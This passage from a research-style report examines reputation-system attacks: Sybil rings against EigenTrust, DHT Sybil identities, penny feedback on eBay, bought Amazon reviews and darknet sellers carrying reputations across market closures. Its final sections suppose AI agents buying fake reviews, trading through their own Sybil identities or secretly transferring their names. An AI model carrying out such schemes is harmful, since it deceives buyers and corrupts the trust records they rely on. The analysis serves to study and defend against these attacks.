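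Mal now registers two Sybil identities. He gives all his trust to the first, the first gives all its trust to the second, and the second gives all its trust back to Mal. Without pre-trusted peers, the traveler can enter this ring through Cal but can never leave. The honest peers therefore lose about 7 percent of their remaining score each round. After 50 rounds their combined score is little more than 1 percent of the total, and it continues to fall toward zero.

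If Ana is pre-trusted and a = 0.1, the traveler escapes from the ring one time in ten:

| | No ring, nobody pre-trusted | Ring, nobody pre-trusted | No ring, Ana pre-trusted | Ring, Ana pre-trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.313 | 0 | 0.361 | 0.256 |
| Ben | 0.313 | 0 | 0.292 | 0.187 |
| Cal | 0.313 | 0 | 0.294 | 0.199 |
| Mal | 0.063 | 0.333 (average) | 0.053 | 0.132 |
| Mal and his Sybil identities together | 0.063 | 1 | 0.053 | 0.358 |

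The ring still multiplies Mal's score by two and a half. Its total score settles at 0.358 however many names it has, because in each round it receives 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.199, or about 0.036, from Cal and loses a tenth of what it holds. Mal would do better with a single Sybil identity that returns his trust directly, which would give him a score of 0.189, slightly above Ben's. Pre-trusted peers limit what a ring can capture, but how well they do so depends on a and on how much trust honest peers give the attacker.

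### The original simulations

Kamvar and colleagues tested the algorithm on small simulated networks, typically with 60 ordinary good peers, 3 pre-trusted peers and up to 42 malicious ones. Good peers supplied an inauthentic file by mistake 5 percent of the time. Malicious peers connected to the peers with the most connections to receive as many searches as possible. A downloader usually chose at random among the peers offering a file, with probability proportional to their scores, because always choosing the highest score would have sent nearly all traffic to one peer. The other 10 percent of the time, it picked a peer with a score of zero so that newcomers could earn trust.

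With EigenTrust, about 10 percent of downloads were inauthentic when malicious peers acted alone and always sent decoys, mostly because of honest mistakes. A ring of malicious peers vouching for one another did not raise that share. With 40 percent of peers in the ring, about 10 percent of downloads were inauthentic with EigenTrust, compared with 87 percent under random selection. Without pre-trusted peers, the ring greatly increased its members' scores, as in the example above.

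In a network of 53 good and 20 malicious peers, the malicious peers did the most damage when they supplied authentic files half the time, which made 28 percent of all downloads inauthentic. They needed fewer authentic uploads to do the same damage when some of them acted as spies, which supplied only authentic files and passed the trust they earned to partners that supplied only inauthentic ones. With about 500 authentic uploads, this strategy produced around 5,000 inauthentic downloads, twice as many as when each malicious peer supplied both kinds of file. The spies' own conduct doesn't expose them because they never send an inauthentic file.

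Kamvar and colleagues discuss two other attacks without simulating them. In the first, an actor with thousands of names could fill the pool of newcomers, sending one decoy from each name and then discarding the name. The actor would control most of the 10 percent of traffic reserved for unknown peers and crowd out honest newcomers. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making each new name pass a test that a computer can't solve. Among AI agents, such a test would also shut out legitimate participants, unless their principals took it for them. In the second attack, a peer sends a virus once in a hundred uploads and good files otherwise, and EigenTrust offers no protection against this.

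The paper's abstract reports that EigenTrust works with up to 70 percent malicious peers, but the simulations assume that the network calculates every score correctly, even though malicious peers would do part of the calculating. Kamvar and colleagues put the limit for a coordinated group at about 40 percent of the network.

### Why no symmetric score is Sybil-proof

Other scoring rules share EigenTrust's problem with rings. A scoring rule is symmetric if it uses only the pattern of who trusts whom, so that renaming the peers doesn't change their scores. It is Sybil-proof if nobody can improve their position by adding false identities. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that no symmetric rule is Sybil-proof, apart from trivial rules that give everyone the same score.

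In the proof, the attacker copies the entire network. In the example, Mal registers four new names and has them report exactly the trust that the original four peers report about one another. The combined network then has two identical halves. The pattern of trust alone doesn't show which half is real, so a symmetric rule must give Ana and her copy the same score. EigenTrust without pre-trusted peers would give each of them 0.156. Mal, who previously ranked far below Ana, now controls a name that ranks level with hers. The argument applies to any symmetric rule, however sophisticated its formula.

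A rule can resist this copying attack only if it is asymmetric, meaning that it treats some peers as special from the start. If Ana is pre-trusted, the copied network receives no trust, because nobody in the real half trusts anyone in the copy. But an asymmetric rule is not necessarily Sybil-proof, and Mal's ring with Ana pre-trusted is a counterexample. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar attack on personalized PageRank, in which an attacker and one Sybil identity give each other very large ratings. Cheng and Friedman did find asymmetric rules that are Sybil-proof. Max-flow scores, which each evaluator calculates from its own position in the network, satisfy their definition of Sybil-proofness.

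Stannat and colleagues add that EigenTrust is not fully distributed, because it relies on pre-trusted peers. Somebody has to choose these peers, and the formula provides no protection if a malicious group gets a member onto the list.

### When the machines that hold the scores fail

A peer that stored its own score could lie about it, so Kamvar and colleagues have other peers, called score managers, store it instead. A distributed hash table is used to find a peer's managers. A hash function turns the peer's identifier, for example its internet address and port number, into a point in an abstract space that the network divides among its peers. The peer responsible for that point becomes a score manager. Several hash functions produce several managers for each peer, and anyone who wants a score asks all of them and takes the majority answer.

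A manager that leaves in an orderly way hands its scores and unfinished calculations to a neighbor. If it crashes, the design relies on copies that the hash table keeps elsewhere. If all copies of a score are lost, the network can recalculate it as long as the raters or their managers still have the underlying ratings. If the ratings are lost too, the peer's score falls to zero, and the peer has to compete with newcomers for a tenth of the downloads.

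The majority vote was meant to keep lying managers from setting a peer's score, and it works best when honest managers hold identical figures. Managers that missed different updates may report three different scores, leaving no majority. Unreachable managers cause a worse problem because they make it easier for malicious ones to win the vote. Suppose each peer has three managers and 20 percent of all peers are malicious. By chance, about 10 percent of peers will have at least two malicious managers. If honest managers are online only half the time while malicious ones always answer, malicious answers will outnumber honest ones in 20 percent of cases. An attacker that stays online during a partial outage can therefore control about twice as many scores without registering any new identities.

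The pre-trusted peers are a smaller target. In the basic distributed version of the algorithm, only they know that they are pre-trusted, and each adds its own share of ap. If one of several goes offline, the others still keep trust from getting stuck in rings. If all of them go offline, each round still removes a tenth of the trust, but nothing replaces it, and the relative scores drift toward what they would be without pre-trusted peers. In the example, Mal's ring would begin absorbing everyone else's trust. Other peers could not easily tell why, since they don't know which peers are pre-trusted.

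In the simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, the pre-trusted peers never went offline and no score manager failed. Ordinary peers were online for between 0% and 100% of the time, but this affected only which peers answered searches.

The evidence is better on a related question, whether a reader can find the right machine at all while peers come and go (churn). Akavipat, Al-Ameen and colleagues, in *ReDS*, simulated lookups in two hash tables, Halo and Kad, where malicious peers redirect searches to one another. In ReDS, each peer records which of its contacts led to correct answers and favors those contacts when it forwards a search. In a Halo network of 1,000 peers, a fifth of them malicious, about 7 percent of lookups failed at first. The failure rate fell below 1 percent as peers accumulated records, then rose to about 1.5 percent as churn made some of those records obsolete. It stayed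 there even though the whole membership turned over, on average, every 800 lookups per peer.

Kad did much worse without such a memory. With a fifth of peers malicious and a quarter of the membership replaced during the simulation, 54 percent of ordinary Kad's lookups failed, compared with 4 to 5 percent under ReDS. When no peers were replaced, 56 percent of ordinary Kad's lookups still failed, so malicious peers caused nearly all the failures.

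These results concern finding a machine, so they don't measure whether an EigenTrust score survives churn. They also assume that a trusted provider issues every identity and that attackers can't choose their place in the table. Without those limits, an attacker could do far more damage.

### How many false reports are too many

Enough false reports will overwhelm the honest ones under any method of combining them. In an example from Akavipat and colleagues, a peer asks 11 others about a malicious contact that succeeds in 10 percent of searches. Five answer honestly with 0.1, and six accomplices answer 1.0. The average is 0.59. The median resists a minority of extreme answers, but here it is 1.0 because the liars are the majority.

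The peer can do better if it has some experience of its own. Suppose its own estimate is 0.3. Under a rule that Akavipat and colleagues call Drop-off, the peer is less likely to include an answer the further it is from that estimate. An honest answer has an 80 percent chance of being included, and a false one has a 30 percent chance. On average, four honest answers and 1.8 false ones remain, and the expected result is 0.17. Akavipat and colleagues still advise against sharing scores for lookups, because sharing brought little benefit in their simulations and created new ways to attack.

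Mundinger and Le Boudec, in *Analysis of a Reputation System for Mobile Ad-Hoc Networks with Liars*, calculated the threshold for a stricter version of this idea. An honest node ignores any report that differs from its current estimate by more than a tolerance d. Suppose the subject behaves well a share θ of the time, a liar always reports the worst possible conduct, and an accepted report counts ω times as much as a direct observation. Provided that θ is greater than d, lies have no lasting effect as long as their share of all observations stays below

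(θ − d) / (θ − d + ωd).

With θ = 0.8, d = 0.4 and ω = 1, the threshold is one half. If second-hand reports count double, it falls to one third. Above the threshold, a false estimate also becomes stable. When 80 percent of observations are lies, the node's estimate alternates between the true value of 0.8 and a false one of 0.16.

The model has only one honest node and one liar, and the liar uses no subtle strategies. Still, the model suggests how outages could help liars. If an outage stops the honest node from reaching the subject directly while the liar keeps reporting, the share of false observations rises, possibly past the threshold, without any change in the liar's behavior.

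### Collusion in the Maze network

EigenTrust's simulations used invented attackers. *An Empirical Study of Collusion Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2007) examined real ones, using logs from Maze, a Chinese network run by researchers at Peking University. Maze's central server logged every transfer. The logs cover about a month in early 2005, with more than 161,000 users and 32 million transfers.

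Maze rewarded uploads with points that brought faster downloads, and an upload earned more points than the same download used up. Two users who sent each other 10 gigabytes of data each gained at least 5,000 points. One user uploaded the same 3-gigabyte DVD image 29 times. Others created new accounts, used the free starting points to download from a main account, and then left the new accounts idle. In *An Empirical Study of Free-Riding Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System*, Yang and Zhang found that the incentives also led more selfish users to whitewash their accounts.

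Lian and colleagues then ran EigenTrust on the logs, with ten well-known users as pre-trusted peers and a = 0.1. Among the 9,568 peers that had uploaded more than 10 gigabytes, 551 received scores roughly a thousand times lower than others with similar uploads. These low scores did not reliably identify colluders, since many of the 14 suspected colluders the researchers had found by other means had high scores, and some honest users had low ones.

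One honest user had supplied files to 722 others, mostly at the same university. People there exchanged many files among themselves but uploaded only 3 percent as much to the outside as they downloaded from it. This pattern resembled a ring whose members vouched for one another, and EigenTrust gave everyone on the campus a low score. An isolated group of honest AI agents, for example within one company, might show the same pattern.

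By contrast, a suspected colluder called Larry in the study gained trust by chance. Of his 29.7 gigabytes of uploads, 29 went to his partners, but a pre-trusted user downloaded 734 kilobytes from him, which was 0.59 percent of that user's small total. A pre-trusted peer in this setup holds at least 0.01 of all the trust in the network, so Larry received at least 0.9 × 0.0059 × 0.01, or 0.000053. This accounts for most of an eightfold increase in his score, which moved him from 1,905th place to 334th. Some of that trust then passed to his partners.

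The researchers could not prove that any user intended to collude. They measured trust by the volume of data a peer had downloaded and did not check whether the files were authentic, so they did not test how well EigenTrust detects decoys. The share of a user's uploads that went to a single machine was a simpler measure and worked better for Maze. It was high for all 14 suspects and low for the two honest campus users the researchers checked. A colluder could evade this measure by renting more machines, which costs more than registering more names.

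### Sybil identities in working hash tables

An attacker that can choose its position in a hash table can register names next to the point where a victim's records belong and take over storing them, so it doesn't need to manipulate ratings. Kamvar and colleagues assumed that a well-designed table would prevent this. But Mainline DHT, the table that helps BitTorrent users find one another, let peers choose their own positions. According to *Measuring Large-Scale Distributed Systems* (Wang and Kangasharju, 2013), it was by far the largest active network of its kind at the time.

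In an earlier study, *Real-World Sybil Attacks in BitTorrent Mainline DHT*, Wang and Kangasharju set up decoy nodes and found around 300,000 Sybil identities in the DHT. A single operator using rented Amazon servers accounted for between 80,000 and 290,000 of them during 2011. The operator needed few resources because its software kept no record of the names it had used. Whenever a peer searched for a name, the software claimed that name, then answered later checks with a random name that nobody compared with the first.

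Wang and Kangasharju saw no malicious use. This operator seemed to be monitoring what people shared, and an internet provider was placing itself next to popular files, apparently to keep traffic inside its own network. But they cite earlier work in which 20 well-placed Sybil identities made up over 90 percent of the peers a user received. *Attacking the Kad Network*, by Wang, Tyra and colleagues, showed that an attacker with modest resources could make a significant fraction of all searches fail in Kad, which had more than a million peers online at once.

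Those measurements are more than a decade old, and defenders have since developed statistical tests for suspicious clusters of names around a point in the table. Searches can then avoid the suspects or give them less weight. But *Active Sybil Attack and Efficient Defense Strategy in IPFS DHT* (2025) describes how an attacker can still forge identifiers in a chosen region of the table behind IPFS, a storage system for a decentralized web, and deny others access to the content listed there. If that content were a seller's reputation, buyers could not read it even though every honest machine was working.

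## Bought feedback and discarded accounts on eBay and Amazon

An attacker has a reason to fake a track record only if it earns more than it costs. Researchers can estimate both amounts on online marketplaces, where buyers pay more to sellers they trust and some sellers pay for good ratings.

### What an established name was worth

Many studies have compared the prices that eBay sellers with different scores receive, but a seller with a better score may also write better listings or answer questions faster. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, removed these differences by having one dealer sell under several names. The dealer, co-author John Swanson, sold vintage postcards and had a score above 2,000 with a single negative rating. He put together 200 pairs of similar lots and sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his usual name and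 the other under one of seven new names. The two lots went on sale in different weeks, with the same starting price and service.

The researchers dropped two pairs because of a pricing error. Among the rest, 63 percent of the lots under the established name sold, compared with 56 percent under the new names. Taking unsold lots into account, the researchers estimated that buyers would pay the established seller 8.1 percent more, or $1.23 on a typical $14.99 lot. The estimate is imprecise, reaching statistical significance only in a one-sided test, and it rises to nearly 20 percent under a different treatment of lots with a single bidder. Some of the premium may reflect personal loyalty, because previous customers were more common among the established name's bidders.

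Sellers with new names received lower prices, which is a form of dues, but the difference was too small to deter outright theft. eBay buyers normally paid before the seller shipped, so a thief who took a new name for every sale could collect more than 90 percent of what Swanson received and send nothing. A dealer who planned to stay in business had more to lose, because if he stole one $14.99 payment and had to start again under a new name, the lower prices would cancel his gain after about a dozen sales. Resnick and colleagues suggest that the time and skill needed to become an eBay seller may have kept dishonest people out.

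Complaints also hurt sellers less than theory predicts. The researchers bought lots from three of the new names, left one or two complaints about each, and then listed 35 more pairs. The names without complaints sold 16 lots and those with complaints sold 14, and the names without complaints did not get higher prices either. The sample was small, and the complaints may have looked suspicious because they came from accounts with no history.

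Yet buyers had good reason to heed an early complaint. Among eBay sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 2.5 percent of sales went badly if the seller had one earlier complaint, compared with 0.7 percent if the seller had none. Resnick and colleagues think most bidders saw only the overall score, positive ratings minus negative ones, and never opened the details. They cite Cabral and Hortaçsu, who found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began displaying it in 2003. If buyers overlook complaints, a dishonest seller doesn't need to switch to a new account.

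### Positive ratings for 29 cents

eBay's score counted each satisfied partner only once, so two accounts could not keep raising each other's scores by trading repeatedly. A seller who wanted a high score quickly needed many partners, and found them on eBay itself. Jennifer Brown and John Morgan counted 6,526 listings by 526 sellers in the second half of 2005 that seemed to exist only to generate feedback, according to a University of California release, *Some eBay Users Abuse Auction Site's Feedback System, Professor Finds* (2007). About three quarters of the listings led to a sale.

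Most of these listings offered an item for immediate purchase at one cent. The seller paid eBay 30 cents in fees, losing 29 cents per sale, but both sides could then give each other a positive rating. Brown and Morgan bought a one-cent ebook on the subject from three sellers. Its advice was to buy 100 almost worthless items and reach a score of 100 within days.

One seller posted 304 such offers in June 2005, at a net loss of $87.64. Once his score reached 598, he offered parcels of undeveloped land with opening bids of $2,200 to $6,000. All his earlier feedback had been positive, but he received no positive feedback for the land sales. Brown and Morgan did not establish that he cheated the buyers. If he did, the $87.64 he lost in preparation was 4 percent of his lowest opening bid for land.

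Limiting each person to one name would not have stopped this trade, because the partners could all have been different people. The penny sales did take place, so the ratings were not strictly false, but they misled land buyers because a one-cent sale added as much to the score as a sale for thousands of dollars. Weighting each rating by the amount paid would have given the penny sales almost no influence, although colluders could respond by passing large sums back and forth.

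### Amazon's market for five-star reviews

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) observed Amazon sellers buying reviews. Research assistants joined private Facebook groups where sellers recruited reviewers. During 2020 they found about 23 active groups on an average day, with some 16,000 members each, although many people probably belonged to several. A recruit bought the product, posted a five-star review and received a refund through PayPal. For about 15 percent of products, the seller also paid the recruit an average of $6.24. Because the recruit had bought the product, Amazon labeled the review a verified purchase.

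The main cost to the seller was the product itself. If a product sells for P and costs M to make, and the reviewer gets no extra payment, one fake review costs the seller

M + P(t + f + c).

Here t is sales tax, about 6.6 percent, f is PayPal's fee of 2.9 percent, and c is Amazon's commission, usually 8 or 15 percent. A genuine sale earns the seller P(1 − c) − M.

Suppose a product sells for $25, costs $15 to make and carries an 8 percent commission. A fake review costs $19.37 and a genuine sale earns $8, so the review pays for itself if it brings in 2.4 extra sales. If the product costs $20 to make, the review costs $24.37 and a sale earns $3, so the seller needs 8.1 extra sales to break even. Fake reviews are therefore most attractive to sellers of cheaply made goods that sell for the same price as better ones. Fake complaints about a competitor cost more because the attacker has to pay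 the competitor's full price, and other sellers share the benefit.

Sherry He and colleagues followed about 1,500 products whose sellers recruited reviewers between October 2019 and June 2020. Most were not newly listed, and their average rating of 4.4 stars was slightly higher than that of competing products. After recruiting began, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. The average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and average sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. But many sellers also cut prices or advertised more at the same time, so the reviews may not account for the whole increase.

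To isolate the effect of the reviews, the researchers used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in March 2020. Sellers of 74 products happened to start recruiting around that time and gained few or no reviews. The best-seller rank number of these products rose by about 22 percent, meaning that they sold worse relative to other products. For products whose sellers recruited at other times, the number fell by about 16 percent. The two groups did not differ noticeably in how they changed prices or advertising.

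The gains from bought reviews were temporary. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio report in *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews* that average weekly ratings fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars within eight weeks after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, and that sales also declined. Products on sale for less than 60 days when recruiting began did especially badly, and two months after it stopped, more than a fifth of their new ratings were one star. This is evidence against the theory that newcomers with good products buy reviews to make up for an empty record.

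Amazon eventually deleted about 43 percent of the reviews of products whose sellers recruited reviewers, and most of the deleted reviews gave five stars. Half of them had been visible for at least 53 days, whereas half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. The products kept most of their improved position in search results for at least two months after recruiting stopped. Sellers had usually made their extra sales by the time Amazon acted. The verified-purchase label didn't help customers spot the fakes, because 98 percent of deleted reviews carried it, as did 96 percent of the others.

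### When a name changes hands

A seller can also buy an established account instead of building or faking a record. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is a name. Customers see the record attached to the name but can't see when its owner changes. In this model there is always a market for names, and bad sellers always buy some of the good ones. If only good sellers bought them, customers would pay more for work under those names, and the extra income would attract bad sellers. Pseudonym laundering also depends on customers being unable to see a change of owner.

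However, the same trade can give owners a reason to maintain a name's good reputation. *The Market For Reputations As An Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2001) considers sellers who are about to retire. Suppose customers pay $40 in advance for a translation from a seller with a successful record and $30 for one from a newcomer. A seller on its last job has no reason to make an effort, just as a donor in the last round of the donation game has no reason to cooperate. But if the seller can sell its name, doing the job well is worth $10, because the next owner can earn $10 more under that name than under a new one. A seller that stays in business gains the same $10 by keeping the name. In the model in *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001), the price of a name also rises after a success and falls after a failure.

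This incentive depends on keeping the sale of a name secret. If customers knew about the sale, they might treat the name as new. Nobody would then pay for it, and a retiring seller would again have no reason to work hard.

Secrecy also makes a good record less informative. Suppose half of all sellers are reliable and succeed 90 percent of the time, while the rest make no effort and always fail. If nobody can sell a name, every successful record belongs to a reliable seller. If retiring sellers sell their names, and reliable and unreliable newcomers are equally likely to buy them, only 75 percent of successful records belong to reliable sellers. By Tadelis's formulas, the premium for a successful record then falls from 58 to 41 percent of the value of a successful job, so an unreliable seller has less to gain from making an effort.

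If 80 percent of sellers are reliable, trade instead raises the premium from 28 to 32 percent. The premium rises because so many reliable newcomers buy established names that customers have more reason to distrust new names. In this version of the model, trade raises the premium only when more than two thirds of all jobs succeed.

Being able to resell a name deters its owner from cheating only if the name will sell for more than the owner could gain by cheating. In Tadelis's model, a bad owner can do no worse than make no effort on one job at a time, but a real swindler could take payments from many customers before the first complaint appears. For cheap goods such as postcards, a bought name would add little to the proceeds, since eBay buyers paid newcomers almost as much as they paid established sellers. A bought name would be far more useful for selling something that customers would never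 buy from a newcomer.

### How much of this applies to AI agents

Fake reviews could be much cheaper for AI agents that sell digital services. If a $25 service costs almost nothing to supply, the formula above gives a cost of $4.37 per fake review, including sales tax, PayPal's fee and an 8 percent commission. A genuine sale would earn $23, enough to pay for five fake reviews. Language models can also write the reviews, but this would have saved Amazon's sellers little, because most of them paid reviewers only the refund.

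Where no marketplace takes a commission, an agent can buy from its own Sybil identities and lose only the transaction fee. Traupman (2007), in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, is unsure whether a fee high enough to stop such deals would still be low enough for honest participants.

Traupman also simulated EigenTrust attackers that gave Sybil identities good scores so that they could cheat under those names and then discard them. On average, Sybil identities that belonged to pre-trusted participants received scores nine times as high as those of other attackers. Creating them lowered a pre-trusted participant's own score by only about 5 percent. A corrupt pre-trusted participant could therefore create high-scoring identities and sell them.

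Agents' names are also easy to transfer in secret. Even if a registry such as ERC-8004 records formal transfers, an owner can privately give someone else a copy of the key that controls the agent. The owner can also keep the name but replace the software behind it, so customers rely on a different program's record.

Fraud levels on eBay and Amazon don't directly predict those on a network without a central operator. Amazon can track a reviewer across millions of products, and the deletions in March 2020 were concentrated on particular reviewers rather than products. Both companies can also close accounts and refund buyers. In a shared log that nobody can edit, false reports would remain, and every reader would have to recognize and discount them. But agents can read a seller's entire history before each purchase, which eBay's bidders apparently did not do, so complaints might influence agents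 more.

A partial outage can also stop the software that screens reviews but not the software that displays ratings. Buyers will then keep relying on ratings that nobody is checking. Amazon took weeks to delete most fake reviews even when its systems were working, so buyers might not notice the failure for some time.

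## Darknet sellers after their marketplaces were shut down

Darknet markets are websites where people trade illegal goods, mostly drugs, under invented names. When one closes, its ratings disappear, but its sellers, its buyers and several rival markets remain. Each of the many closures is therefore a natural experiment in losing reputation records. *Collective dynamics of dark web marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2020) covers 31 markets between 2011 and 2019. Police raided nine of them, the administrators of twelve ran off with their users' money, three closed voluntarily, and seven were still running.

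A darknet buyer who pays and receives nothing can't sue, so the markets offer two other protections. The first is escrow, in which the market holds the payment until the buyer confirms delivery or a few weeks pass. The second is a public rating for each seller, much like eBay's. Some sellers refuse escrow and demand payment in advance, which leaves buyers with only the rating. With escrow, the market's administrators hold large sums and can steal everything at once, which users call an exit scam.

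### Carrying a name to another market

After a market closes, a seller can register its old name on another market unless someone else registers it first. Booij, Verburgh and colleagues (2021), in *Get Rich or Keep Tryin'*, describe how sellers prove who they are with PGP, an encryption program. Each seller displays a public key on its profile and keeps a matching private key secret. Anyone who saved the public key can test the seller on the new market without needing the old one. They can check the signature on a message the seller signed with the private key, or encrypt a message with the public key and see whether the seller can read it.

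But the key doesn't preserve the ratings, which disappear with the market unless someone has copied them. Grams, a search engine for darknet markets, let buyers look up a seller's name or key and see the seller's accounts elsewhere, with past sales and feedback. Its administrator shut it down in December 2017. *Potential Influences of the Darknet on Illicit Drug Diffusion* reports that police closed DeepDotWeb, another site that buyers relied on for information, and that Reddit closed a forum on the subject. A seller could therefore still be able to prove their identity after every public copy of their ratings was gone.

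A seller's key also has to exist before the market closes. The FBI shut down Silk Road, the first large drug market, in October 2013. *Online Black-Markets* describes sellers' reputations as untouched, because buyers recognized their keys on other markets. But only about two thirds of Silk Road's sellers used PGP keys, and Booij and colleagues found a sharp rise in new keys after the closure. Those new keys couldn't prove anything about earlier sales. By 2015, about 90 percent of sellers had a PGP key.

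Later markets made it routine for sellers to link their new accounts to their old ones. Archetyp encouraged sellers to do this by posting signed messages that pointed to their profiles on earlier markets, according to Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market*. When Archetyp went offline in June 2025, sellers posted proof of their identities on forums within hours, and regrouped faster and in larger numbers than after earlier closures.

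### Operation Onymous

In November 2014, police from the United States and 16 European countries closed several markets, including Silk Road 2, Cloud-Nine and Hydra. For *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017) used weekly copies of pages from these three markets and from two that stayed open, Agora and Evolution. The copies covered 7,280 sellers between January 2014 and March 2015. Software found similar seller names on different markets, and the researchers checked by hand which ones belonged to the same seller. They then counted how many sellers from the five weeks before the operation were still trading on Agora or Evolution.

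| Where the seller had traded before | Still selling after 4 weeks | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Only on markets that police closed | 6% | 8% |
| Only on Agora or Evolution | 75% | 81% |
| On both kinds of market | 86% | 89% |

A quarter of the sellers whose accounts and ratings were intact had also stopped after four weeks, because of fear, ordinary turnover or gaps in the data. The much larger losses in the first row may be partly due to the missing ratings, but the comparison can't isolate their effect. Police had seized the closed markets, so sellers there had more reason to expect arrest. They also had to open new accounts, while sellers on the surviving markets could keep using their old ones.

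The figures don't show how many sellers quit. The researchers matched names rather than keys, so sellers who took an unrelated name counted as gone, as did those who moved to a smaller market. Immediate renaming on a large scale is less likely, though, because the number of new sellers joining Agora and Evolution each week fell after the operation and didn't rise again until early 2015. If most of the missing sellers had returned there at once under new names, registrations should have jumped, unless genuine newcomers had almost stopped arriving.

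Trade recovered without most of the old seller names. Feedback, which the researchers used as a measure of sales, declined for about nine weeks and then climbed well above its earlier level. Prices didn't rise. Sales had been spreading across more and more sellers before the operation, but that trend stopped. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni think buyers responded to the risk by buying from fewer sellers, whom they trusted.

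### A closure without police

Evolution benefited most from the recovery, but in March 2015 its administrators blocked withdrawals and disappeared with about $34 million. Police weren't involved, so this closure helps show how much of the earlier disruption came from fear of arrest. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* counted seller names across 39 markets and found 627 fewer after Onymous and 910 fewer after Evolution closed. Many names can therefore disappear without a police raid. But Evolution was the largest market, and its sellers lost money as well as ratings, which may have driven some out of business.

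Eschenbaum and Liebert (2022), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, used names and PGP keys to follow sellers from Evolution to Agora and found that only about a tenth moved. That is close to the share after Onymous, even though matching keys also makes it possible to find sellers who changed their names. Those who moved had been among the best-rated, most with ratings of at least 99.5 out of 100. They had to build new ratings on Agora, and in the following month these clustered around 93, in the bottom 15 percent.

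The researchers compared what each seller charged for the same drug in the same quantity before and after the move. Prices fell gradually to about 9 percent below their earlier level after seven to nine weeks, then recovered after twelve or thirteen, which is about how long a new seller needs to build a high rating. The estimated loss averaged $4,800 per seller over the period. Sales, which the researchers had to estimate from coarse categories, seemed to grow as fast as before.

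This discount is a form of dues, and sellers gave it even though they could prove who they were. It is close to the 8 percent premium that Resnick and colleagues estimated for an established name on eBay, where buyers had more protection.

Norbutas, Corten and Ruiter (2020), in *Reputation transferability across contexts*, analyzed more than 7,500 seller accounts and 2.5 million feedback messages from three markets, and found that sellers who brought a history from an earlier market did better than newcomers. This is consistent with the price discount on Agora, because a seller can do worse than before and still do better than a newcomer. But the comparison is between different people, and the sellers who moved also had experience and perhaps loyal customers, so their record may not explain their whole advantage.

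In an experiment with legal online work, Corten, Kas and colleagues (*The role of contextual and contentual signals for online trust*, 2023) found that ratings from another platform may increase trust only if they concern the same type of job and the worker has no ratings on the new platform. An AI agent with hundreds of good reports as a translator might therefore gain little from them when it offers to write software on another platform.

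### Operation Bayonet

In early July 2017, the FBI took AlphaBay, then a leading market, offline without announcing it. Many of its users moved to Hansa, which Dutch police had secretly taken over. The police ran Hansa for 27 days, reading private messages, then closed it and announced the operation.

van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, looked at where sellers went next. Registrations on the forum of another market, Dream Market, rose from about 20 a day to more than 60. The researchers took all 220 sellers who joined in July and August and searched for each name in Grams, which also returned accounts with the same key. They could connect 131 of them to AlphaBay, Hansa or both. About half of the 220 had come from AlphaBay alone and only 2 percent from Hansa alone. (The article's text gives 40 percent for AlphaBay, but its chart and its count of 131 imply half.)

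The published percentages give this breakdown:

| What the new seller on Dream Market kept | Share of the 220 |
|---|---|
| Old name and old key | 39% |
| Old name, new key | 12% |
| New name, old key | 5% |
| Neither, but still traceable | 4% |
| No traceable past | 40% |

Some sellers in the fourth row revealed their old identity by registering the new key with an old email address. Other sellers may have hidden theirs without making this mistake, and would then be in the last row with genuine newcomers.

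Van Wegberg and Verburgh concluded from the timing that many sellers in the last row were experienced sellers hiding their pasts. Sellers from AlphaBay arrived quickly after it closed. Around the time police revealed their control of Hansa, the number of arrivals with a known past leveled off, while the number without one kept growing. Sellers had just learned that police might have linked their usernames to their real identities, so keeping a long and excellent record could have become dangerous.

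That explanation is plausible, but the study has no figures for an ordinary month, when some new sellers would also have had no traceable past. Hansa had been a small market, so few sellers would be expected to arrive from it in any case. By late July, most AlphaBay sellers who wanted to move may already have done so.

The 39 percent who kept both name and key and the 6 to 8 percent who reappeared after Onymous are consistent, because the studies started with different groups of sellers. The Onymous study took sellers from closed markets and looked for them elsewhere, whereas the Bayonet study took new arrivals on a surviving market and looked into their past. US officials put the number of sellers on AlphaBay at more than 40,000, and fewer than 130 of them are in the Bayonet sample. Most could have quit, renamed themselves or moved elsewhere without affecting that study's percentages.

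ElBahrawy and colleagues tracked users by their bitcoin payments rather than their names. They grouped the addresses that seemed to belong to one user, so a user who changed names but kept the same bitcoin wallet could still be recognized. Across 24 closures, total trade returned to its earlier level within nine days on average, and in half the cases within three. Five days after a typical closure, the number of regular users still trading was 85 percent of its level on the day of the closure. This suggests that fewer people quit than the lists of names imply. But the data can't show how many sellers stayed, because they also include buyers, who outnumbered sellers on AlphaBay by about five to one.

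### Impostors and unsafe refuges

The second row of the Bayonet table, an old name with a new key, is ambiguous. The researchers treated these sellers as veterans taking precautions, but an impostor using a well-known name would look the same. Buyers could not tell the two apart either, and a seller who changed keys for safety lost the easiest way to reassure them. The seller could sign the new key with the old one, but Booij and colleagues note that this proof becomes useless if the page displaying it disappears.

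Some impostors copy the real seller's public key onto their own profile. Booij and colleagues expect this to be rare because impostors can't read messages that buyers encrypt with the key, but nobody has measured it. Sellers can prove that a public key is theirs only by using the matching private key. Even a seller who does this may not be the person who earned the account's reputation. During the Silk Road investigation, police operated partly through accounts that had belonged to other users, and so took over those users' records.

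Dishonest sellers also imitate reliable ones by using false accounts and invented feedback, as *Trust in Cryptomarkets for Illicit Drugs* (2023) describes. Cuevas and Christin (2024) found in *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?* that ratings, though coarse, still help identify potentially dishonest sellers.

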